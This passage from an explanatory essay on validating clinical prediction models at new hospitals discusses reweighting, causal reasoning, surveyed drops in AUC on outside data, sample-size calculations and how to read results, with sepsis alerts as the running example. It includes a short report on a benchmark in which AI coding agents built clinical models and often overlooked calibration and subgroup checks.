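If 10% of the development patients are over 70 and 50% of the new hospital's patients are, reweighting the development data to match the new hospital counts each patient over 70 five times and each younger patient 0.56 times. This method assumes that p(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, is the same at both hospitals. The development data must also include some patients of every kind the new hospital sees, since weights can't make up for a missing group. Reweighting also requires the new hospital's inputs, so the developer already has to collect outside data.

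Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the two hospitals use different monitors, which produce different numbers for the same patient. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution and try importance weighting, but it barely helps. The measurements need to be recalibrated instead. A change in the distribution of heart rates looks much the same in the data whether the patients or the monitors have changed.

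Causal modelling tries to resolve this with a diagram that shows how the data arise, with arrows from causes to effects, and marks everything that may differ between hospitals. The developer then builds the model from relationships that should stay stable. In one of Butler and colleagues' examples, smoking causes lung cancer, which causes weight loss. If a health service starts screening more people, doctors will find cancers earlier, before patients have lost much weight. A developer who foresees this can leave weight loss out of the model, accepting somewhat less accurate predictions at first so that they stay reliable when screening changes.

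This approach depends on the diagram being right. Here, the screening policy affects only weight loss. If wider screening also uncovered many slow-growing cancers in people who never smoked, the link between smoking and a lung cancer diagnosis would change too. Smoking, which the developer kept as a predictor because it seemed stable, would then become unreliable. The developer could not detect this from records made before the new policy.

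Even with only one input, x, and one outcome, y, the development data cannot show which causes the other. Every p(x, y) can be written both as p(x) × p(y|x) and as p(y) × p(x|y), so the data fit equally well whether x causes y or y causes x. The direction matters because it suggests which relationship will stay stable between hospitals. If lactate (x) causes sepsis (y), the natural candidate is p(y|x), and if sepsis raises lactate, it is p(x|y). Doctors know from physiology and experiments that the second is closer to the truth. With more variables, the pattern of correlations can rule out some causal diagrams, though usually not all, and it still does not show which causal relationships will change at a hospital that supplied no data.

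No method that uses only the development data can ensure that its model is accurate at every hospital. Suppose that 20% of patients with high lactate develop sepsis at both the development hospital and hospital B. Hospital C's patients have exactly the same records, but its doctors treat them sooner, and only 8% of those with high lactate develop sepsis. The method would produce the same model for hospitals B and C, so the model's risk estimate could not be right at both. Adding hospital C's inputs would not help, because they look the same as hospital B's, so developers would need outcomes from hospital C to detect the difference.

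The two-scanner dataset has the same problem in a purer form. When all the diseased patients went through scanner A, "bright strip" and "disease" have the same value for every patient, and the images don't show which of the two the label refers to. Someone who knows about scanners could tell the company to crop the edges, but the company would then depend on that person having thought of every difference between the machines. Zech and colleagues found the reversed images at Mount Sinai only by searching manually.

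These methods are still worth using. Balancing the prevalence between NIH and Mount Sinai brought the internal AUC down to 0.739 and the Indiana AUC to 0.732, so the internal figure became a good estimate of the external one. But balancing required data from two hospital systems, cases from both, and a researcher who already suspected the shortcut. The Indiana X-rays were also needed to confirm that it had worked.

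A hospital can train Epic's revised model on its own patients. It then no longer has to assume that risks are the same at other hospitals, but it still has to assume that they will stay the same at its own. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. It found no decline in performance over those months, but it needed the later patients' outcomes to check.

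## How much performance changes on outside data

The Epic Sepsis Model and the pneumonia network both did worse at new hospitals, but two well-known failures can't show how common such drops are or their usual size. Estimating these requires surveys that compare the internal and external results of many models.

### The typical drop

Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2015) followed up 127 newly published risk models in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent and reveals worse prognostic discrimination*. They found an external validation for only 32 of them, and entirely different researchers had done the validation for only 22. On external validation, the AUC fell by a median of 0.05. It fell by at least 0.03 for 19 models and rose by that much for none.

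In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) compared how 86 algorithms performed on internal and external data. Of these, 70 (81%) did worse on external data. The drop was at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%), on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yu and colleagues found no study feature associated with the size of the drop, so a developer could not have used their results to predict which algorithms would perform as well on external data.

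Recent reviews show similar average drops in AUC on external data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) includes six studies of CT or MRI models with both internal and external results, and the median drop was about 0.03. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers 47 studies of intensive care patients at risk of a sudden loss of kidney function. Nine of the studies that tested their models externally give 12 clear pairs of internal and external AUCs, with a median drop of about 0.06.

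The largest average drop comes from models that predict whether a patient's temperature will fall too low during surgery. Yesil (2026), in *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation*, summarises a systematic review of 28 such studies in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The pooled C-index, which measures discrimination on the same scale as the AUC, was 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation. Differences between hospitals are a likelier cause than overfitting, which Yesil blames, because the pooled C-index was also 0.84 on the training data. The drop may also have arisen because the internal and external figures came from different models, since the review pooled each group separately.

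### The spread around the average

In six of the 12 kidney-injury comparisons, the AUC changed by less than 0.04, and in the other six it fell by 0.09 to 0.13. None was close to the median of 0.06. One model had an internal AUC of 0.799 and scored 0.763 and 0.676 on two outside datasets. A team that had tested it only on the first outside dataset would have concluded that it performs nearly as well on outside data.

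The AUC rose in only one of the 12 comparisons, from 0.940 to 0.951, and that result is hard to trust. The same study reported a sensitivity and a specificity that both round to 100%. Those would imply an AUC of almost exactly 1, so the figures can't all come from the same patients.

Results for Parkinson's disease vary even more. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies. Twenty had an external test, and ten of those gave internal and external figures that could be compared. Performance fell in eight of the ten and rose in two. The accuracy of a brain-wave model rose from 99.7% to 99.9%, while the AUC of a voice-recording model fell from 0.98 to 0.78. In the worst case, a brain-imaging model lost 29 percentage points of accuracy on scans from another dataset.

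Some models lose all their predictive power on outside data. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from 1,513 patients in five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia to build models that predicted response to treatment. A model built on one trial predicted outcomes accurately in that trial but did no better than chance in the others. When they pooled the data from all but one trial and tested the resulting model on the one left out, the predictions were no better.

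This result is worse than most in the surveys, possibly because response to a drug is much harder to predict from a patient's baseline data than a fracture is to see on a scan. If baseline data are only weakly related to response, most of what a model learns will be specific to its trial. Sloppy record-keeping probably isn't the cause, because trials have written rules about who can join and how staff measure symptoms.

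The table puts these results together. Changes are external minus internal, so a minus sign means a drop.

| Source | Models | Tested on outside data | Typical change | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siontis and colleagues | Risk models | 32 of 127 | AUC −0.05 | 19 fell by 0.03 or more, none rose by that much |
| Yu and colleagues | Deep learning in radiology | All 86 (a condition of entry) | 81% fell | 49% fell by 0.05 or more, 24% by 0.10 or more |
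| Suleman and colleagues | CT and MRI | All 6 (a condition of entry) | AUC −0.03 | AUC −0.01 to −0.04, specificity +4 to −24 points |
| Shi and colleagues | Acute kidney injury | 14 of 47 | AUC −0.06 | AUC +0.01 to −0.13 |
| Pinto Neto and Pinho | Parkinson's disease | 20 of 264 | 8 of 10 fell | Accuracy +2 to −29 points, AUC −0.07 to −0.20 |
| Yesil | Low temperature in surgery | Not given | C-index −0.08 | 95% interval for the external average: 0.71 to 0.82 |

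A hospital therefore can't reliably estimate how a product will perform on its own patients by subtracting a standard amount from the seller's internal score. The sepsis alert had an AUC of 0.86 on its 1,000 test patients. Subtracting 0.05 gives an estimate of 0.81 for a second hospital, but if the alert's AUC changed the way the kidney-injury models' did, it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.87.

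*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) expresses this kind of uncertainty as a prediction interval. It pools four studies of AI models that identify emergency patients likely to become critically ill, and reports an average AUC of 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). The prediction interval, which estimates the AUC in a new setting, runs from 0.803 to 0.922 and is more than twice as wide. A hospital considering such a model needs the prediction interval. Further studies would narrow the confidence interval, but they would not reduce the differences between hospitals that widen the prediction interval.

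### Losses that the AUC hides

One of the six radiology models, which detects neck fractures, had a sensitivity of 85% internally and 86% on an older group of injured patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. If 10% of scanned patients had a fracture, the share of alerts that were correct would drop from 61% to 24%. The study had only 50 patients without a fracture, so the 95% interval around the 70% is roughly 56% to 81%. That is still well below 94%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Suleman and colleagues say specificity generally declined most, but their table doesn't support this. It gives specificity for four models, of which two improved and one lost a single point.

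Calibration can fail more badly than discrimination. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a paper in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies* about a model that sorts pregnant women by risk. Its developers trained it on Asian benchmark datasets and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. The AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.865, which many buyers would still accept. But the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies, rose from 0.045 to 0.234. An average gap of about 23 percentage points makes the predictions too inaccurate to tell a woman how likely she is to have complications.

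Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUC was 0.581. The group was small, so the 95% interval was wide (0.43 to 0.73), and the model may have been no better than chance or may have been moderately useful. Some of the drop in AUC would occur with any model that relies on glucose, because glucose varies less within this group. But the false-positive rate in the group was 67%, and a clinic using the model would have had to deal with those false alarms whatever their cause.

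The choice of training data affected performance about as much as the move to Nigerian data did. Models trained on one pair of public sources scored 0.920 on the Nigerian records, while those trained on another source scored 0.816. Similarly, in the radiology review, a model for finding multiple sclerosis lesions had an external AUC of 0.933 when its developers added synthetic lesions to the training data and 0.836 when they did not.

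### Models built by AI agents

All these comparisons depend on which tests researchers chose to run and publish. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) fixed the tests in advance and had AI agents build the models. Each agent is a program in which a language model writes, runs and revises code. Four agents, all using Qwen3.8 Flash, worked on 15 prediction tasks from ten clinical datasets. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with 12 hours per attempt. The agents received labelled training data and the test patients' inputs, but never saw the test outcomes or their own test scores.

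Five of the tasks used test patients from another cohort, hospital or period. In one, on predicting deaths in intensive care, the agents built some models from data that included the test hospitals and others from data that left those hospitals out. Zhou and colleagues then scored both kinds on the same 11,133 hospital stays, so case mix can't explain any difference between the scores. The task on breast cancer deaths used the same design, with a later period in place of new hospitals.

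Zhou and colleagues rescaled each AUC as (AUC − 0.5) / 0.5, so that chance scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1. They treated the similar measure for survival times in the same way. For sepsis they used a score that rewards timely alarms and penalises false and missed ones. The table gives the share of the internal score that remained after the change, for a simple baseline model and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

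| Change between training and test | Simple baseline | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer patients from a different cohort | 100% | 99% |
| Breast cancer patients from a later period | 99% | 103% |
| Deaths in intensive care at new hospitals | 99% | 100% |
| Sepsis at a new hospital | 52% | 52% |
| Sepsis at a new hospital, with 500 of its patients added to training | 65% | 67% |

Codex beat the baseline on all five tasks, but on each one it lost about the same share of its score on outside data as the baseline did. The loss depended much more on the task than on the quality of the modelling. The two agents designed for automated research, AIDE and AI Scientist v2, did somewhat worse, keeping 85% to 86% of their scores on the different breast cancer cohort.

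Several differences could explain why intensive care models kept their scores while sepsis models lost about half of theirs. The intensive care data came from 208 US hospitals, so those models were trained on many sites, while the sepsis models were trained on one hospital system and tested on another. Death also means the same thing everywhere, but whether a patient counts as septic can depend on which tests and drugs the staff order. The sepsis comparison is also less clean because the internal test used different patients and the alarm score may be more sensitive than an AUC to a badly placed threshold. The later-period test on breast cancer records was mild too, since all the records date from 2010 to 2015.

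Using data from the 500 local patients raised Codex's sepsis score from 0.231 to 0.299, still a third below its internal score. The improvement fits the experience with Epic's revised model, which hospitals train on their own records.

The agents rarely looked for problems that the task description didn't mention. They checked performance by age or sex in only six of 168 valid experiments. In the four tasks on deaths in intensive care, the oldest third of patients had the lowest score of any age group in every valid experiment, and the gap between the best and worst age groups averaged 0.065 to 0.084. The baseline models had almost the same gap, so the agents didn't create it, but a hospital relying on the agents' work wouldn't have learned about it. The agents also tended to overlook calibration when the task didn't mention it. Codex's average calibration error was about three times the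 baseline's. When Zhou and colleagues added calibration to the stated goal of one task, the agents' average calibration error fell from 0.172 to 0.016 and the AUC stayed about the same.

Agents can also leak information by accident, for example by using later observations in earlier predictions. Zhou and colleagues checked 13 of the sepsis experiments for this and found it in three.

### Biases in the evidence

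Published drops in performance mix two effects. If leakage or repeated tuning inflated the internal score, part of the drop at a new hospital is that inflation disappearing, and the rest is a real loss of performance. The difference may not matter to a buyer, but it matters to the argument for separate data. The inflation supports Premises 1 and 2, and a cleaner split of the original data would remove it. Only the real loss supports Premise 3.

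Reported scores are often inflated. The median accuracy in the Parkinson's studies was 95.3%, and 46 of the 264 studies gave only the number of recordings or images, so readers can't tell how many people those came from. Smaller studies also reported higher accuracy. This link was clearest among studies that relied on cross-validation (a rank correlation of −0.38) and absent among those with a single held-out set (−0.01), as one would expect if cross-validation on small samples inflated the scores. The best evidence for Premise 3 therefore comes from designs that leave little room for inflation, such as the pneumonia study's controlled experiment and the hidden outcomes in Auto-MD-bench. They show that performance can fall sharply at a new hospital, though it doesn't always fall.

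Unpublished failures, however, can make the published drops in performance too small. External tests are uncommon in every field that these reviews cover. *Artificial intelligence in orthopedic trauma surgery* (Wurm, Ertel and Laue, 2026) found external or multicentre validation in 22 of 146 studies. A team whose model fails elsewhere can leave the test out of its paper or adjust the model until it passes. Independent researchers may have the opposite incentive, since the failure of a widely used product is easier to publish than its success.

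The models with the highest scores have often not been tested on outside data. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found near-perfect results mainly in studies that recognised existing disease, often using the same public benchmark data. Studies that forecast a later outcome had lower internal scores and more external tests. In one, a model that used chest X-rays to predict loss of kidney function fell from a C-index of 0.903 on internal data to 0.851 on external data. In another, a model of disease progression fell from an AUC of 0.93 to 0.85.

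Researchers also tend to choose outside data that are easy to get. Of the 47 kidney-injury studies, 23 used MIMIC-III, 15 used MIMIC-IV and ten used eICU, all of them public databases, while only 15 used records from local hospitals. Both MIMIC databases come from one Boston hospital and overlap in time, so testing a model built on one with data from the other is barely an external test. Moving from MIMIC to eICU is a bigger change, but both cover American intensive care patients, and after so many studies, the results on each database have probably influenced how later teams build their models. Public data can also have labels of unknown quality. In the Parkinson's review, 161 of the 264 studies did not state how patients were diagnosed, and many of these used public collections.

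An external score can be too high for the same reasons as an internal one. According to Yesil's summary, many of the surgical models used information collected during an operation to predict an event in that same operation. As with antibiotic orders in sepsis, testing at a second hospital would not reveal this problem.

In small samples, measured performance can rise or fall by chance. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Apelian, 2026) tested a model of death after gynaecological cancer surgery on 416 outside patients. The AUC was 0.752, with a 95% interval from 0.570 to 0.935, so the model could be anywhere from slightly better than chance to excellent. Two versions of the model had sensitivities of 57.1% and 42.9%, or 4/7 and 3/7, so as few as seven of the patients may have died.

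If a model has a true AUC of 0.8 at two hospitals and each test includes 100 patients with the outcome, the second measured AUC will be at least 0.05 lower than the first about 8% of the time by chance alone. With 30 such patients in each test, this rises to about 22%. Chance probably accounts for many of the gains and some of the largest drops in the surveys. But it produces gains as often as drops, so it can't explain why the surveys found far more drops.

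## Building a separate validation dataset and reading its results

Surveys of other models don't show how well the sepsis alert will work on a particular hospital's wards, so someone has to measure it there. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) sets out five steps: obtain a suitable dataset, make predictions, measure performance, assess clinical usefulness and report the results. Suppose the company follows these steps at a second hospital without changing the alert.

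### Choosing the patients

The dataset should consist of the patients the product is intended for, in this case adults on general wards, six hours after arrival, whom doctors are not already treating for sepsis. A large dataset that leaves out some of these people is a poor substitute. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a British research cohort of people aged 40 to 69, which can't be used to test how a model performs on younger or older patients.

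Eligibility rules can use only what staff know when the alert makes its prediction. It is better to keep patients who went home within two days and check whether they came back, even though nobody observed them for the whole period that the prediction covers. Patients who leave early rarely have sepsis, and nurses can't identify them at hour six, so dropping them would make sepsis look more common, and alerts more reliable, than they are on the ward.

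Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, include a similar rule in a framework for stating exactly what a validation should estimate. Of 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to include an external validation, they found that 50 described the kind of change being tested, such as new hospitals or a later period, 23 described it only vaguely, and 17 only discussed external validation as future work.

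The company should then include every eligible patient over some period. If it instead picked 500 patients with obvious sepsis and 500 who were obviously well, 83% of alerts would be correct at the first hospital's sensitivity and specificity, compared with 30% at that hospital, only because half the patients now have sepsis. Sensitivity and specificity would probably be too high as well, because the borderline patients are missing. If the company knew what share of each group it had sampled from a complete list, it could correct the predictive value by weighting, but weighting could not make up for the missing borderline patients.

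Routine records can cause a similar problem even when no one deliberately picks the patients. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* points out that doctors use earlier results to decide who gets the definitive test. If the company included only patients who had a blood culture, it would be testing the alert on people whose doctors already suspected an infection.

### Deciding who had sepsis

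The reference standard is the best available way of establishing each patient's true condition. No single test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so the company could ask two doctors to review each record, with a third to resolve disagreements. These doctors must not see the alert's output. Suppose reviewers at the first hospital had seen it and, as a result, reclassified 20 of the 140 false alarms as sepsis and five of the 20 missed cases as something else. Sensitivity would have risen from 75% to 84% and positive predictive value from 30% to 40%, even though the alert had not changed.

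*Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline, therefore asks researchers to state whether the people who interpreted the reference standard could see the AI's results. In the *EDIT-B consortium* study of a blood test for bipolar disorder, clinicians in Barcelona, Paris and Copenhagen made the diagnoses without seeing the test results, and a laboratory in Italy ran the test without knowing the diagnoses.

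Studies of diagnostic tests have not always masked results or set cut-offs in advance. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a 2015 review, examined 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker, as a test for sepsis in newborns. Only two reported whether they had masked the results, and 16 chose their cut-offs after seeing the data. In ten, the reference standard included a test that researchers were comparing with procalcitonin, which gives that test an unfair advantage.

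Blinding the reviewers isn't enough if the ward staff saw the alerts. An alert prompts nurses and doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help define the outcome under Sepsis-3. The company can avoid this by using records from before the hospital switched the alert on, or by running the alert without showing it to staff.

For sepsis, the alert's inputs and the outcome can't be completely independent, because blood pressure and some blood results are used in the alert and also help to show organ damage. The company can at least separate the two in time by taking the inputs from the first six hours and the outcome from the next two days.

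Labels produced by software need checking against patient records too. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* relied on database queries, which the researchers confirmed by reviewing 35 randomly chosen patient records. Sepsis-3 cases made up 2.9% of that study's encounters, so a simple random sample of 35 would contain about one such case. Reviewing a few hundred records, with extra cases of sepsis, would give much more information about errors in the labels.

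### Running the locked product

The company now runs the actual software on the records, including the code that converts units and fills gaps. Riley and colleagues stress that an external validation applies the model as originally specified, without refitting it. They also recommend plotting the distribution of the predictions. If the second hospital reports lactate in a different unit, many implausibly high predicted risks may reveal a conversion error, which the company can correct before anyone looks at the outcomes.

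Some patients will have no lactate result. Excluding them would remove many of the patients doctors were least worried about, and the alert has to work for them too. Riley and colleagues call the handling of missing data in external validation unresolved, but they say that if the developer specified a method for use in practice, the study should mainly test that method. Filling the gaps with results from later in the stay would test the alert on data it would not have when used on a ward.

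Exclusions can also make sites hard to compare. In Wong and colleagues' study of Epic's revised sepsis model, the rule about first-hour scores removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory.

The sepsis alert scores each patient once, but many products rescore patients throughout their stay. For those products, the company must decide in advance what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested Epic's revised model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, without first training it on local patients. The researchers first used one score per stay, taking the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked, hour by hour,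 whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

Part of this gap probably comes from averaging the results for each hour since admission, which ignores the model's ability to score patients higher early on, when most sepsis begins. In Wong and colleagues' study, the fall was much smaller, from 0.82–0.92 per stay to 0.75–0.85 per prediction with a 12-hour window. Still, nurses respond to individual alerts, so a hospital also needs the per-prediction results.

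### Measuring performance and usefulness

Riley and colleagues recommend that every validation include a calibration plot with a smooth curve, because grouping patients by predicted risk can hide errors. Their example is a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, tested on 38,642 patients. The average prediction was almost exactly right, with 1.01 deaths for each one predicted, and the AUC was 0.81. But the calibration slope was 0.72, and the curve showed that the model overstated risks above 20%. When they divided the patients into ten equal groups, nine had predicted risks below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%, so the grouped results hid the errors at the highest risks, where they were largest. The sepsis alert's results have the same weakness because they put everyone at 50% or more in a single row.

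Such errors may or may not affect decisions. If doctors would treat anyone with a 10% risk of death, it makes little difference whether a patient's risk is 60% or 80%. Net benefit measures the effect on decisions by putting true and false alerts on one scale:

net benefit = (true alerts / n) − (false alerts / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the lowest risk at which staff would think it worth acting. At 15%, t/(1 − t) is 15/85, or 0.18, so finding one case is worth between five and six unnecessary checks. Riley and colleagues say researchers should set t before the analysis, after talking to clinicians and patients. The sepsis team chose 15% because of the workload, so it would have to ask the nurses whether they accept that ratio.

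At the first hospital, the alert found 60 cases and raised 140 false alarms per 1,000 patients. With each false alarm weighted at 0.18 of a case found, its net benefit was 60 − 140 × 0.18, or about 35 per 1,000, equivalent to finding 35 cases with no false alarms. On the same scale, checking nobody scores 0 and checking everybody scores −82. If nurses would accept only three unnecessary checks per case found, the alert's net benefit would fall to 13.

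At a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, the alert would find 15 cases and raise 149 false alarms, for a net benefit of −11. By the nurses' standard it would be worse than no alert, even though its AUC, sensitivity and specificity are the same as at the first hospital. A poorly calibrated model can still have a positive net benefit. The heart attack model had one at every threshold below 44%, and it did better than treating everyone at every threshold.

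### How many patients

The size of the dataset depends on what the company wants to measure and how precisely. To estimate a sensitivity p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, it needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

patients who have the disease. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139. If 3% of patients have the disease, the study needs about 4,600 in all. Even then it has only about an even chance of including 139 cases, and it would need about 5,300 patients to be 95% sure of getting them. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

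A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. With 100 cases, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call such rules a starting point but object that they ignore the model and the setting. Precision also depends on the spread of predicted risks, among other things.

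They recommend calculating the required sample size separately for the AUC, the ratio of observed to predicted cases, the calibration slope and net benefit, then using the largest. Their example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as 43% did. The AUC required 347 patients and the ratio 423, but the calibration slope required 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. Under the rule of 100 events, 233 patients would have been enough.

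The table applies the same formulas to the sepsis alert, assuming that 8% of patients develop sepsis and that the alert is well calibrated. The slope figure is rough because I assumed everyone in a row of the first hospital's results had the same risk. I added sensitivity, which is not one of their four criteria.

| What the company measures | 95% margin | Patients | With sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
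| AUC of 0.86 | ±0.05 | 740 | 59 |
| Observed cases divided by predicted, if truly 1 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 1,150 | 92 |
| Calibration slope of 1 | ±0.15 | 1,430 | 115 |
| Net benefit as a share of its maximum, 0.44 | ±0.10 | 1,620 | 130 |
| Sensitivity of 75% | ±5 points | 3,600 | 289 |

The rule of 100 events would give the company 1,250 patients, enough for the first two rows but not the others.

These calculations assume that the company can guess the alert's performance in advance. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) allows for uncertainty in that guess. For the same COVID-19 model, but with different assumptions from Riley and colleagues' example, its method required 1,181 patients, while the standard method required 1,056. That 12% increase seems small enough to justify accounting for the uncertainty.

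### Subgroups and sites

Even a dataset of 3,600 patients can leave a company unsure how its model performs in some groups. In the Boston-area study of Epic's revised model, the alert caught 62% of sepsis cases overall but only 35% in patients under 34. That group had only 54 cases, so the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 48%. The model ranked these younger patients well, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.75 in patients over 69, but few reached the alert threshold. A company that compared only AUCs between age groups would have missed the low detection rate in younger patients.

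Each subgroup needs its own sample-size calculation. Only 0.7% of the stays by patients under 34 involved sepsis, so collecting 139 cases would take nearly 20,000 stays. A company that can't collect that many should at least publish the interval, so that nobody mistakes a lack of data for evidence that the alert works equally well for everyone.

Adding patients from the same hospital also does not reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between hospitals. Suppose the alert's true AUC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the company wants to know the average. The margin of error is about ±0.10 whether it tests 4,000 or 40,000 patients from one hospital. Spreading the original 4,000 patients over three hospitals, the number the FDA's draft guidance suggests, reduces the margin to ±0.06, and spreading them over eight reduces it to ±0.04.

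The original Epic model is a large-scale example. Patel and colleagues' pooled AUC came from 922,754 patients, yet its 95% interval was 0.09 wide. They attributed 99.7% of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* similarly warns that the result of a single external validation can depend heavily on the choice of dataset. It recommends internal-external cross-validation, in which researchers develop the model on all sites but one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat the process until they have tested it on every site.

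### Reporting the results

*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* explains that STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models such as the sepsis alert. Whichever applies, the company should report how it chose the sample size, whom it excluded, how it handled missing inputs, and the results for each site with their intervals. Riley and colleagues also ask for the distribution of predicted risks, because later researchers need it to plan their own studies and to interpret a disappointing result.

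### Reading a drop

Suppose the AUC was 0.86 at the first hospital, with 80 cases, and 0.80 at the second, with 100. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 0.12, so chance could explain nearly all of the observed drop, or the true drop could be twice as large.

Labels are the next thing to check, because checking them doesn't require data from more patients. If the second hospital defines sepsis differently, the company can relabel the same patients by the first hospital's definition and see whether the AUC recovers. For Epic's revised model, the definition alone could change the AUC by 0.09.

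To look for overfitting, the company can test the locked alert on new patients from the first hospital. If the AUC is about 0.80 there too, overfitting or leakage inflated the original score, and differences at the second hospital explain little of the drop. A calibration slope well below 1 also suggests overfitting, but it can equally mean that the inputs relate differently to the outcome at the second hospital.

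*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) proposes measuring how much the case mix differs between the development and validation datasets before interpreting the model's performance. One method is to pool the datasets and fit a "membership model", a logistic regression that uses each patient's inputs and outcome to predict which dataset the patient came from. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the two groups of patients are nearly indistinguishable, and the study tests only whether the original result can be reproduced. A higher AUC means the study tests whether the model transfers to different patients. The framework also compares the average and spread of the predicted risks in the two datasets, on the log-odds scale.

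They applied this to a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, developed in primary care and tested on three other datasets:

| | Development | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| With a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUC of the membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
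| AUC of the clot model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Shift in log-odds needed | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | +0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

The patients in Test 1 closely resembled the development patients, and the small drop in AUC could be due to chance. The predicted risks were too high, though. A shift of −0.52 turns a predicted risk of 20% into 13%. Because the recorded patient characteristics were similar, the cause was probably something the model didn't include, or a difference in how doctors identified clots.

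The AUC rose in Tests 2 and 3 because the patients' risks varied more, which makes patients easier to rank. The rise doesn't mean that the model fit those patients better. It still needed recalibration in Test 3, where its AUC was highest.

The method requires patient-level data from the development hospital, which companies often won't share. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish at least the mean and standard deviation of their predictions on the log-odds scale. The method also gives only one measure of similarity for a whole dataset, even if some patients in it resemble the development patients and others don't.

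### Matching patients with a generative model

Debray later worked with others on measures of discrimination that weight patients to adjust for differences in case mix. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on development patients, the autoencoder reconstructs similar patients well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar a patient is. Unlike a logistic membership model, it can pick up unusual combinations of inputs. The developer can train it once and share it with other hospitals without sharing any records.

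To match the datasets, the researchers apply importance weighting to the outside patients. Each patient's weight is their similarity to the development data divided by their similarity to the outside data. If performance recovers after weighting, the drop came mainly from case mix. If it doesn't, the model may have overfitted, or the relation between inputs and outcome may differ between the datasets.

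They tried this on 10,693 patients from the five largest centres in a Dutch registry of transcatheter aortic valve implantation, which replaces a heart valve through a blood vessel or small incision. The outcome was death within 30 days, which occurred in 3.3% of patients. They left out each hospital in turn, trained a logistic regression on 80% of the patients at the other four, and validated it internally on the remaining 20%. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome.

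Four of the five hospitals showed a gap between internal and external results. After matching, the gap shrank or disappeared for Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 but stayed larger for Hospital 5. The matched result suggests that the model developed without Hospital 4 still works for patients like those it was built on, although a standard validation would have suggested that it transferred poorly. At Hospital 4, the error rose gradually as patients became less familiar, then jumped for the least familiar tenth. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the development hospitals could use this model if software withheld predictions for very unusual patients.

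Matched results are not enough for a hospital that wants to adopt a model, because its unusual patients need predictions too. So the researchers also divided each outside hospital's patients into familiar and unfamiliar groups without weighting them. The model did markedly worse on the unfamiliar group at all five hospitals. That group was a substantial share of patients at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, where the researchers recommend adapting the model.

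The Brier score makes these comparisons harder to interpret. Even with perfect risk estimates, it is about 0.03 in a group with 3% mortality and 0.09 in one with 10%. If unusual patients die more often, their score will be worse even if the model estimates their risk just as well. The reported AUC also differs between the groups, so mortality is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

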